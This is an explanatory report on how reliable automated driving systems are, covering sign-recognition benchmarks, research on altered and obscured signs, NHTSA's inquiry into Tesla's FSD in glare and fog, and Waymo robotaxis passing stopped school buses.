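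Suppose a car brakes sharply for no reason once every 5 miles and meets a real emergency once every 100,000 miles. A passenger on a 15-mile ride will feel about three needless jolts. If engineers add a one-second delay that filters them all out, the ride becomes smooth, and the chance that it includes an emergency in which the delay would matter is about 1 in 6,700. Over a million miles of testing, however, the car will meet about ten emergencies and react a second late to each. These figures are invented, but in general a passenger on a short ride will notice the smoother braking and is very unlikely to see the delay cause harm.

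Uber had a respectable case for avoiding needless braking. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's figures do not show how many of these followed an unnecessary stop, but sudden braking makes such crashes more likely. Delaying braking by a second can be reasonable if another safeguard can act during that second. The NTSB criticized Uber for removing Volvo's automatic braking and the second operator without an adequate replacement, and that criticism holds whatever Uber's motive was.

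Tesla's film did a different kind of harm. It hid from the public that test drivers took over every three miles, and any danger came from what owners might then believe about their own cars. The test drivers were doing their job when they took over, and the choice of take did not change how any car drove. Nobody has shown how many owners relied on the film, and the Californian buyers' joint claim failed because of the same difficulty.

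Tuning for smoothness changes the car itself. Even an engineer who knew about the delay and rode in the car every day would seldom see its effect, because those rides would go well. The bad outcome would happen on some other trip, to someone who had not agreed to take part in a test.

The remedies differ as well. Tesla could have corrected its film by adding a line to the caption saying that drivers had taken over about once every three miles in testing. To measure the delay's effect, Uber would have needed to stage emergencies on a closed track or in simulation, with dummies crossing where no crossing was marked, and compare the car's stopping distance with the delay on and off.

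## Reading worn, blocked and altered road signs

Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg consistently. Road signs should be easier to identify than people because they stand still and each kind has a fixed shape, colour and symbol. Software read signs more accurately than people as early as 2011, but the test used photographs that researchers had already cropped and sorted.

### The German benchmark

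*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes a sign-recognition test that a team in Bochum made by filming about ten hours of driving in Germany and cutting the signs out of the video. They published 51,840 images of 43 kinds of sign and kept 12,630 of them for the test. The winning entry, from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, combined several neural networks and identified 99.46% of the test signs correctly. Thirty-two people who shared the test images averaged 98.84%, and the best individual, who worked through the whole test set, got 99.22%. The Institut für Neuroinformatik, which ran the benchmark, lists a later network at 99.71% on its results page.

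The winner beat the best individual by about 30 images. The test covered only about 420 physical signs, with 30 images of each taken as the car approached it, so a single difficult sign could have erased the lead. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on that many signs would not rule out an error rate of one sign in 140.

People and software made different mistakes. More than 70% of the best individual's errors were on speed limits, especially in small images where the digits were hard to make out. The networks were more accurate on those but misread some signs with reflections or graffiti, which people find easy. One type of sign, a yellow diamond, caused more than 15% of the networks' errors. They misread about half the images of it, the ones so overexposed that the yellow had mostly disappeared.

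The task was much easier than driving. Every image contained one sign, which a person had already found, and the answer was always one of 43 kinds. All the filming was done in daylight in one country. The organisers also dropped any sign that appeared in fewer than 30 frames (1.2 seconds of video) and any kind of sign with fewer than nine examples left. These rules helped make the contest fair, but they cut the list from 70 kinds to 43 and removed many of the rare cases.

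### How a car uses a sign

A car has to find a sign, classify it, and then decide whether to obey it. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip company Qualcomm that does much of this with a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The table lists the usual steps and what can go wrong at each.

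| Step | What the car does | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sign | Picks it out of the scene, where a sign 200 metres away may be 10 pixels wide | Branches, snow, a sharp viewing angle |
| Classify it | Matches it to a known kind | Fading, dirt, graffiti, glare |
| Decide whether it applies | Works out which road, lane and direction it governs | A sign knocked out of line, a sign for a parallel road, a sign on a vehicle |
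| Compare earlier frames | Links successive views of the same sign | A very short glimpse, a sign that moves |
| Check the map | Compares it with the signs on record | Roadworks, an out-of-date map |

A car can read a sign correctly and still be wrong to obey it. In France, for example, coaches carry discs on the back showing the speed limit for the coach itself. Qualcomm's system checks whether a sign is on or near the car's road, whether it is within 100 metres, and whether it faces the car. A disc on a coach just ahead would meet all three conditions. A further program then judges whether the sign's content applies to the car, and it would have to rule out the disc. The car can't ignore all signs on vehicles, because drivers must obey the folding stop arm on an American school bus.

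Qualcomm's system missed 0.49% of signs in 221,068 recorded sequences from more than 60 countries. At that rate, a car that passes 200 signs a day would miss about one a day. The 0.49% does not include signs that the system found but misread. On a separate set of harder scenes, the detector found 73% of signs using single frames. Linking the frames raised this to only 74%, but cut false alarms from 34% of detections to 29%.

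### Signs in poor condition

*Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) presents 970 pairs of pictures from National Highways, the UK highway authority. In each pair, one picture shows a sign undamaged and the other shows the same sign at an inspection. The most common fault was a loose or detached sign face, with 184 cases, and the rarest was vandalism, with 20. The team built the collection to train software that spots damage, so it does not show what share of signs on the road are damaged.

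Accuracy can fall sharply when signs are partly blocked. In *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to photograph signs on real streets, some partly hidden by objects such as branches or billboards. A network trained on 11,000 images of fully visible signs correctly identified 95% of visible signs and 64% of blocked ones. It did worst when more than about half the sign was hidden, though a person might struggle with some of those too.

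The team then tried to fix the problem by training on pictures of clear signs with squares and stripes pasted over them. Networks trained this way correctly identified between 55% and 82% of the real blocked signs. Another network, whose training included real photographs of blocked signs, reached 99%. This result covers only 12 kinds of sign, but it suggests that blocked signs had simply been an edge case for the first network.

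Small, rare and unfamiliar signs cause smaller losses. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, gathered more than a million images of 454 kinds of sign from around the world and trained 19 models on them. The table compares ResNet50, a standard image network, with CLIP, the most accurate of the 19. CLIP had first learned from captioned pictures.

| Test images | ResNet50 | CLIP |
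|---|---|---|
| All | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| Smaller than 30 by 30 pixels | 87.7% | 93.1% |
| Rare kinds of sign | 83.8% | 92.9% |
| Collections left out of training | 89.0% | 93.5% |

The last row includes the German benchmark. When Zhao's team trained 19 models without any German images, none got more than 95% of the German signs right, compared with 99.46% for the winner in 2011. The error rate was about ten times higher, although part of the increase may come from having 454 kinds of sign to choose from.

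Qualcomm's detector shows the same weakness when finding signs. After training on data from 14 European countries, it scored 0.55 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, but its score fell to 0.38 on Qualcomm's worldwide recordings. The sensors were the same, so the drop came from differences in the roads and signs. Training on the worldwide recordings raised the score to 0.65.

Filming from a moving car also lowers accuracy. *SignRAG* (2025) describes a system that compares each sign with a library of official designs. In video from a car, it correctly identified about 82% of 181 regulatory signs in Ohio, around 13 points lower than under ideal conditions. None of these tests measures the separate effects of fading, dirt and snow.

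### Signs that someone has altered

Researchers have also altered signs to see how small a change can mislead a classifier. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few stickers resembling ordinary graffiti on a stop sign, and a research network classified it as a speed-limit sign. In 2020 the security company McAfee made a small change to a 35-mile-an-hour sign. The camera in an older Tesla read it as 85, and the car's cruise control began to speed up. Mobileye, which made the camera, replied that a person could have misread the sign too. McAfee also reported that a newer version of the camera did not make the mistake in limited tests.

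More recent classifiers still have this weakness. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested four networks that got 96–99% of clean German signs right. Their scores fell to 71–76% when the team added misleading patches of light, 57–71% with shadows and 50–67% with printed patches. The team used a computer to search for the most harmful light and shadow, so ordinary sunlight and shade would do less damage. Training the networks to link each sign with a description in words raised scores by 3 to 13 points on shadows, but by only 2 to 5 on printed patches.

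Larger models that combine vision and language may be more robust. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the performance of conventional networks fell by 33–74% under attack, while that of vision-language models fell by less than 8% on average. Those figures cover lane-keeping and vehicle detection as well as signs.

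### Do the errors show a lack of understanding?

Such errors may mean that the software does not understand signs, and the blocked-sign study gives this view some support. Someone who knows what a stop sign is can usually recognise one behind a branch without having practised on signs behind branches, whereas the network had to be trained on photographs of them.

But misreading a sign is weak evidence of not understanding it, since even the best person in the German test misread speed limits. The errors on blocked signs also nearly disappeared with better training data, which suggests that missing examples caused them.

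Tests of whether models understand what signs mean are more directly relevant. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested general-purpose models on explaining complex signs, such as those that assign lanes to directions. Without extra training, the best model was right 68% of the time. By contrast, *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) found that many small models read signs in computer-generated scenes about as well as people did. The models in these studies were much better at reading signs than at working out their consequences. They all date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have come out since.

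Zhao's team found another sign of shallow learning. CLIP, trained to match images to the names of signs, got 95.5% right, but its score fell to 67% when the team added a description of the scene and the traffic rule to each name. A person who knew the rules would not do worse after being reminded of them. Training with the descriptions raised CLIP's score to 95.8%, but the team cautions that this measures classification, not whether a model understands traffic rules.

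A car can handle most signs without a full understanding of traffic law. At a stop sign, it only has to detect the sign reliably, determine that it applies and stop at the line. Wider understanding matters more when the right action depends on the surroundings, as in Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole.

### Do laboratory results carry over to cars?

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether altered signs mislead cars that people can buy. Their study, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, used four recent models from best-selling brands in the United States. Two could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, giving five pairings of car and sign. For each pairing, the team tried three published ways of hiding a sign from software, each in two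 versions, and drove past three times.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two worked every time, both on the same car's reading of stop signs, and one used the 2018 method. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of about 52% for their altered signs on unfamiliar software.

According to the team, this is because the cars store the signs they recognise. The team showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there, and cleared it from memory only after passing the spot. An alteration can therefore hide a sign from such a car only if it works at every moment when the car could otherwise recognise the sign.

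As with a demonstration that needs five clean runs in a row, a method with a 50% chance of hiding the sign on each of five independent tries has only about a 3% chance of hiding it for the whole approach. The team applied the same reasoning to the 2018 method, using the research program for which the altered sign had been designed. The method hid a stop sign in 57% of single frames on average, but in only about 7% of whole approaches.

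Remembering signs makes a car less likely to miss a real one but more likely to act on a false one. If an alteration meant to create a false sign had the same 50% success rate on each of five chances, it would work at least once 97% of the time. A car that misread a speed limit once while approaching the sign might keep the wrong number until it had passed.

Memory cannot fully explain the low success rate. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attempts, and the car that failed did remember them. Wang and colleagues call memory only a possible major factor. Another possible reason is that commercial software differs from the research programs for which the team designed the alterations.

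The test conditions also favoured the cars. The team drove at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with just under four at 30 miles an hour. If an alteration had an independent 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide it for all 22 seconds less than 1% of the time, but for all four seconds 41% of the time. With only three runs, an alteration that worked on half of all approaches would also have a one in eight chance of failing every time.

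The study is still good evidence that a classifier's error rate on single images is a poor estimate of how often a car misses a sign. The German benchmark also supports this. The networks read the overexposed yellow diamond correctly in half of its images, so a car that remembered one correct reading would have had the right answer.

Extra frames help much less when every view has the same fault. A faded sign is faded in all of them, and a branch may cover a sign until the car is almost level with it. Lidar can find a sign in the dark because road signs reflect laser light strongly, but a branch or a layer of snow can block the laser as well as the camera. A map can show a permanent stop sign that the car cannot see, which makes it the best safeguard against wear. It does not help with unrecorded temporary signs, which are common at roadworks.

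The benchmark and the car-park test therefore both omit the most important measure of reliability, the number of signs a car misses or wrongly obeys per thousand it passes. Measuring this would require driving the same cars at normal speeds past clean, worn and partly hidden signs, and scoring both what each car does and what its display shows.

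## Glare, fog and dust: the US inquiry into Tesla's driving software

Low sun, fog or dust can obscure most of a camera's view at once, even on a road the car has driven many times. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes in these conditions involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), driver-assistance software that relies on cameras alone.

### How light defeats a camera

A camera's sensor is a grid of pixels. Each pixel measures the light that reaches it over a fraction of a second, up to a limit. Past that limit the pixel is saturated and gives the same maximum value however much more light falls on it. With a low sun in view, a white lorry and the sky behind it may both register as the maximum, and then no software can find the edge between them in that frame. The camera can shorten its exposure to keep the bright areas within range, but a pedestrian in dark clothes may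 then be almost black against a black background. Lens flare occurs when bright light scatters inside the lens, especially a scratched one, and lands on pixels that should be dark.

Fog and dust scatter light on its way to the camera, so distant objects fade into a grey background. In uniform fog, an object at distance *d* keeps about e^(−3*d*/*V*) of its contrast, where *V* is the visibility, the distance at which 5% is left. If the visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22% of its contrast, and one 150 metres ahead keeps about 1%.

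A car braking at 0.7 g from 60 miles an hour needs about 52 metres to stop, or about 106 metres if the driver takes two seconds to react. In that fog, a person supervising the software would have to spot a stopped car when less than 5% of its contrast remained. People cannot do this reliably either, which is why careful drivers slow down.

### An experiment with flashing lights

Emergency vehicles expose cameras to bright, changing light. By 2025, Teslas on Autopilot had crashed into parked police cars, fire engines and ambulances in 16 documented cases. Investigators had mainly blamed distracted drivers. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested in *PaniCar* whether the lights could also confuse the software.

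Researchers filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. Emergency lights fitted to the Civic were off for the first 15 seconds and flashed for the rest. They then ran four widely used object detectors on every frame. A detector gives each object a confidence score from 0 to 1, and a driving system ignores objects that score below a threshold.

The scores for the Civic stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but swung widely with them on, and those from three of the four detectors fell below 0.4 at times. In another recording from the Tesla, one detector scored the car at 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on, although the team chose the second frame to illustrate the effect. Recordings from six other driver-assistance cameras and a phone mostly showed similar swings. With one set of lights, both the flashes and the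 scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. A car at 60 miles an hour travels about 21 metres in one cycle.

The size of the effect depended on the lights and the time of day. With red and blue lights, one detector scored the car below 0.4 in about a fifth of frames, but with blue lights alone it scored the car above 0.9 in about nine frames out of ten. The team also filmed a car from five metres away as daylight faded. The same detector's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest light and 0.59 in the dark, so a demonstration beside a police car at noon would not have shown the problem.

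Feldman and colleagues tried three published trackers, which follow an object from one frame to the next. None made up for the detections lost in bad frames, although memory helped commercial cars with altered stop signs.

The study doesn't explain the Tesla crashes, because the team had no access to Tesla's detectors and used ones trained on general photographs. The weakness was partly due to a gap in training. A large public collection of driving images had no pictures of emergency lights flashing at night, so the team added artificial lights to about 27,500 night scenes. Two detectors retrained on these scenes, with a filter to remove flare, gained 0.20 in average confidence and 0.33 in their lowest scores. NHTSA told the team it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present".

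A low score alone does not show whether the road is empty or has a car on it that the detector cannot make out.

### Noticing that the cameras cannot see

Degradation detection is software that checks whether the cameras' view is good enough to drive by and warns the driver if it isn't. Tesla developed its version when it began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021, and released the software as an update to new and existing cars.

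| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras can see | Normal driving | False alarm |
| Cameras cannot see | The driver has no reason to take over | The driver can take over, if there is time |

A car can therefore fail to see and, separately, fail to detect that it cannot see. A demonstration in clear weather covers only the top row of the table, so it tests for neither failure. A car with no degradation detection would give the same perfect ride, and might look slightly better because it would never raise a false alarm.

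Engineers face the same trade-off as Uber's did with emergency braking. A more sensitive detector catches more real camera blindness but also interrupts drivers more often for harmless haze, and they learn to ignore it. The warning must also come early. At 60 miles an hour, a driver who needs 106 metres to stop needs about four seconds' notice. If the alert comes one second before impact, when the car is 27 metres away, a driver who takes two seconds to react will hit the obstacle before braking.

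### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

NHTSA opened inquiry PE24031, covering about 2.4 million cars, on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD switched on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Krisher (2024) reported in *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* that in one of them, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

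An earlier NHTSA inquiry into Autopilot found 467 crashes and 14 deaths. It ended in April 2024 after Tesla issued a recall to strengthen the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention. Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told Krisher that the inquiry had been "putting the onus on the driver rather than the car" and had not examined why the cars failed to detect emergency vehicles.

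On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it covered an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, which had caused one death and one injury. The truckers' magazine Land Line explains that the upgrade means NHTSA had found enough to suggest the problem may be real and significant.

NHTSA also narrowed the suspected defect. In 2024 it suspected that the software failed to react properly to poor visibility, and in 2026 that the software's degradation detection failed to notice poor visibility and warn the driver. The narrower claim is easier to defend because NHTSA does not have to show that cameras alone are unsafe. A driver-assistance system that cannot see in fog may still be acceptable if it hands control back in time.

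The evidence so far suggests that Tesla's FSD software did not warn drivers in time when its cameras were impaired. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes its investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the alert came too late or not at all. In each of those, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

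The nine crashes may not be the full number. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office in 2026, Tesla relies on cars to transmit crash data, so the most severe crashes may be the easiest to miss because they can destroy the transmitter. NHTSA was also looking at six more recent incidents that might be related.

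Even a complete count of failures would not give a failure rate, because NHTSA would also need to know how many miles the cars had driven on FSD in glare, fog and dust. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help but would not separate the miles by weather.

### Tesla's update and the three crashes out of nine

Tesla began work on an improved version of its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. NHTSA's closing report on the first phase refers to updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes. In March 2026 the agency still had no information on when Tesla had released this update or which cars had it.

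Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which means it would probably not have affected the other six. A crash could count as affected even if the update would only have alerted the driver slightly earlier and not prevented the crash. Tesla knew the details of all nine crashes when it made the estimate, just as Uber knew the details of its own crash when it reported that its revised software would have braked for Elaine Herzberg. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 70%.

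### The July 2026 request

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One is for e-mails, test records and reports related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had supplied earlier in the case. NHTSA wrote that the document appears particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a system that uses only cameras.

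The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the document's title. If the guess is right, the document could help NHTSA show that Tesla knew of the weakness, though the agency's own description of it does not claim that much.

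NHTSA also asked Tesla to say, for each crash, whether a feature called "direct photon count" would have improved detection. Tesla said in April 2025 that the feature had eliminated the loss of vision in glare. The name suggests that the software works from the sensor's raw measurements, without first converting them into an ordinary picture. This could help because many sensors record 4,096 levels of brightness and an ordinary picture has 256, so the conversion can erase faint differences between a car and the fog around it. But raw data cannot restore detail in a saturated pixel or remove light that has already scattered in the lens.

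NHTSA also asked Tesla for the studies behind a 2024 change to its "FSD Degraded" alert, which turned the alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The chime could alert a driver looking away from the screen, who would not notice the colour. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, such as too many false alarms. The agency wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

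The letter also lists 15 statements, mostly posts by Tesla and Musk on X, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", in reply to a video a driver had filmed inside a car using FSD in poor visibility. Even in bad weather, a demonstration like this doesn't test degradation detection, because a car that can see through the snow and one that drives blindly along an empty road would look the same on video.

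When someone said in a video that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied in another post that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's 2016 film similarly overstated its cars' abilities, but these posts were about a product that customers were already using.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, and by early December the agency had announced neither.

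### Cameras alone or several sensors

Musk has defended using only cameras by comparing cars with people. In 2021 he said that "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets" and concluded that cameras and artificial neural networks were the way to a general solution (quoted by Contrary Research). He has also called lidar expensive and unnecessary (Fortune, 2025).

The comparison shows that vision can be enough to drive as well as people do in conditions where people drive well. The comparison is less useful for fog, where people also crash. A person who cannot see usually knows it and can slow down, lower the sun visor or pull over. The crashes in NHTSA's file suggest that Tesla's software often could not detect poor visibility and respond to it.

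In private messages that Electrek published, Musk wrote that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information, which made a car with both less safe than a car with cameras alone. When radar detects an obstacle and the cameras don't, the software has to choose which sensor to rely on, and a wrong choice leads to needless braking or a crash. Musk accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said that no such radar existed, which Electrek's editor disputed.

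Musk's low opinion of ordinary radar has some support. NHTSA opened the Autopilot inquiry in 2021 after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. Tesla only began removing radar in the middle of that year, so most of those cars probably had it. Ordinary car radar measures speed well but locates objects only roughly. Software therefore tends to discount echoes from stationary objects, including parked fire engines, because they might come from a bridge or a roadside sign.

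Radar would be a more useful addition to a car's cameras in fog and dust, and lidar in glare. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so most of the signal passes straight through. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark and copes with a low sun better than a camera does. But the wavelength of that light is shorter than a droplet is wide, so fog scatters it much as it scatters visible light.

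Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar together. Thirumalai told Axios that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three than with one or more removed, though the published interview gives no figure for the difference. "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much," he said. The comparison may also be unfair to cameras, because a system designed around three kinds of sensor will perform worse without one, while a company that starts with only cameras can design around their limits. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said that camera-only systems can "approximately match" a human driver, but he considers that too low a standard for a car with no driver, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*. He also argues that the sensors have become much cheaper with each generation of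 Waymo's hardware (Electrek, 2026).

Tesla responds by citing its driving record. On the July 2026 earnings call, Elluswamy said the robotaxis' 380,000 unsupervised miles had disproved the "so-called experts" who wanted lidar and radar (quoted in DSHR, 2026). The miles came from six cities in two states, according to Sina Finance's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript* (2026), but Elluswamy did not say how many were in fog, dust or low sun. If 1% were, then by the rule of three, 3,800 miles without a notable incident would rule out only a failure rate higher than about one in 1,300 miles in those conditions.

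Comparing the records of Waymo and Tesla would not settle the matter either, because the companies differ in much more than lidar, as Koopman points out in *To Lidar or Not To Lidar*. Tesla gathers data from a large fleet and does not confine its system to mapped areas, while its rivals use smaller fleets and detailed maps, and operate without drivers only in particular places and weather. Any difference in crash rates could come from those choices.

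Even if a second kind of sensor is no more accurate than the cameras, it can help the software detect errors. If radar indicates a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, the mismatch shows that something is wrong, even before the software can determine which is right. With cameras alone, the software has to judge the quality of a picture from the picture itself. This is feasible when the sun has saturated half of the pixels, but harder in thin, even fog, where a picture of a road with a hidden car can look almost the same as a picture of an empty one.

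More sensors do not guarantee that the software will use them well. Uber's test car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, and it detected Herzberg in time to stop but still hit her.

A useful test of degradation detection would place a stopped vehicle in artificial fog or facing a low sun, and record the time between the cameras losing their view and the car warning the driver or slowing down. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for such intervals, including the time between an obscurity first coming into view and the system recognising it. To count false alarms, testers would also have to run the same cars through harmless haze.

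Those intervals matter even more for Tesla's Cybercab. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the car has no steering wheel or pedals. Passengers therefore cannot take over when warned, and the car itself has to slow down or pull over when its cameras fail.

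## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, but in the autumn of 2025 they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. In the cases that led to a recall, the cars slowed or stopped for the bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out.

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, red lights flash and a stop sign on a hinged arm swings out from its left side. Traffic behind the bus and oncoming traffic on an undivided road must stop and wait until the signals are off.

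A stopped school bus is an edge case like Koopman's construction worker with a stop sign, because every part of the scene is familiar but the right response depends on how the parts combine. At a stop sign on a post, a driver stops and then goes when the way is clear. When the sign is on the extended arm of a school bus, the driver must stay stopped until the arm folds back. In Texas, a driver on the far side of a divided road need not stop at all. Drivers who do have to stop must wait even when the road looks empty, because the bus may be hiding a child who is about to cross, so software that checks only whether its path is clear will get this wrong.

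### From Atlanta to Austin

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car approached the right-hand side of a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, turned left and drove off along the bus's whole left side. It passed children getting off, the extended stop sign, and the arm that swings out from the front of the bus to keep children clear of it.

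Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the Waymo car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The car approached from the side away from the stop sign, so this explanation may account for its first move, but not for the rest of the manoeuvre, which took the car past the sign.

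A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. The agency reasoned that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had probably happened before.

In 2024 the Austin school district in Texas fitted all 519 of its buses with cameras to catch drivers who passed illegally. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, and the district discovered Waymo's violations only when the Atlanta case prompted it to review its footage, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports. By 20 November it had counted 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

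Those figures come from Austin ISD's letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), in which the district's lawyers demanded that Waymo stop running from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. They pointed out that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district in writing that software updates were in place. But Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, and the latest violation the district had then recorded was on 14 November. The five cases therefore show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but they are weak evidence that the update itself failed.

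Waymo refused to suspend service. If its cars are safer than human drivers overall, taking them off the road for eight hours a day would shift some trips to more dangerous cars. Koopman mentions less drastic options in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from the buses.

### The cause given in the recall

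Waymo filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 cars, on 10 December 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traces the fault to a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would then drive on to make room.

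The feature existed before the fault, which began only with a software release dated 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and the new predictions led it to treat waiting cars as obstructions.

Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, before that release existed. The rule of three uses failure-free miles to put an upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound applies only to the software that drove those miles. Koopman writes that if the school bus failures were new, the earlier miles had not predicted how the new software would behave, and if they were old, Waymo had either missed them or not fixed them.

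Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in such incidents, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software gives staying still for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. The recall changed nothing on the road because every affected car had already had the fix for more than three weeks. There was also a sign before the recall that the fix was not enough. On 1 December a Waymo car passed an Austin bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

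The recall report may not explain all of the earlier cases either. It links 12 citations to the fault, the first on 25 September, but the district had counted 19 violations since August. Some of the other seven may not have led to a citation or may have had a different cause.

Waymo noted that no collisions had occurred and that a car driving past a bus could still detect and avoid people. This safeguard is real but weaker beside a bus than on an open road, because a child can step out from in front of the bus too close for the car to stop. At 20 miles an hour, a car braking at 0.7 g needs about 6 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly.

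### Seven buses in a car park

In early December, the Austin school district offered to help Waymo. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. The session lasted four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said.

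The evidence doesn't show that training on the buses failed. Waymo told The Independent in January that it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" and was still reviewing it, so the cars that passed buses in the meantime may not have been running software that used the data.

The session was also limited because seven buses in a car park can show how different makers' lights look from many angles but cannot reproduce a row of cars overtaking in the next lane or a bus that seems to be waiting for the car to move. According to the recall report, a situation like the second was to blame.

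By mid-January the district's count had risen from 19 to 24. Schools were open for about five of the eight weeks in between, so the rate had fallen from about 1.5 violations a week to about one. At the old rate, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer violations in that time, so the drop could easily have been luck.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026. Its preliminary account of one case, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a very different failure from the one in the recall report.

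At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its lights flashing and two stop signs extended. The weather was clear. The road had two lanes in each direction and a turning lane but no divider, so traffic both ways had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then overtook it.

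The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop signs. A car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger cars.

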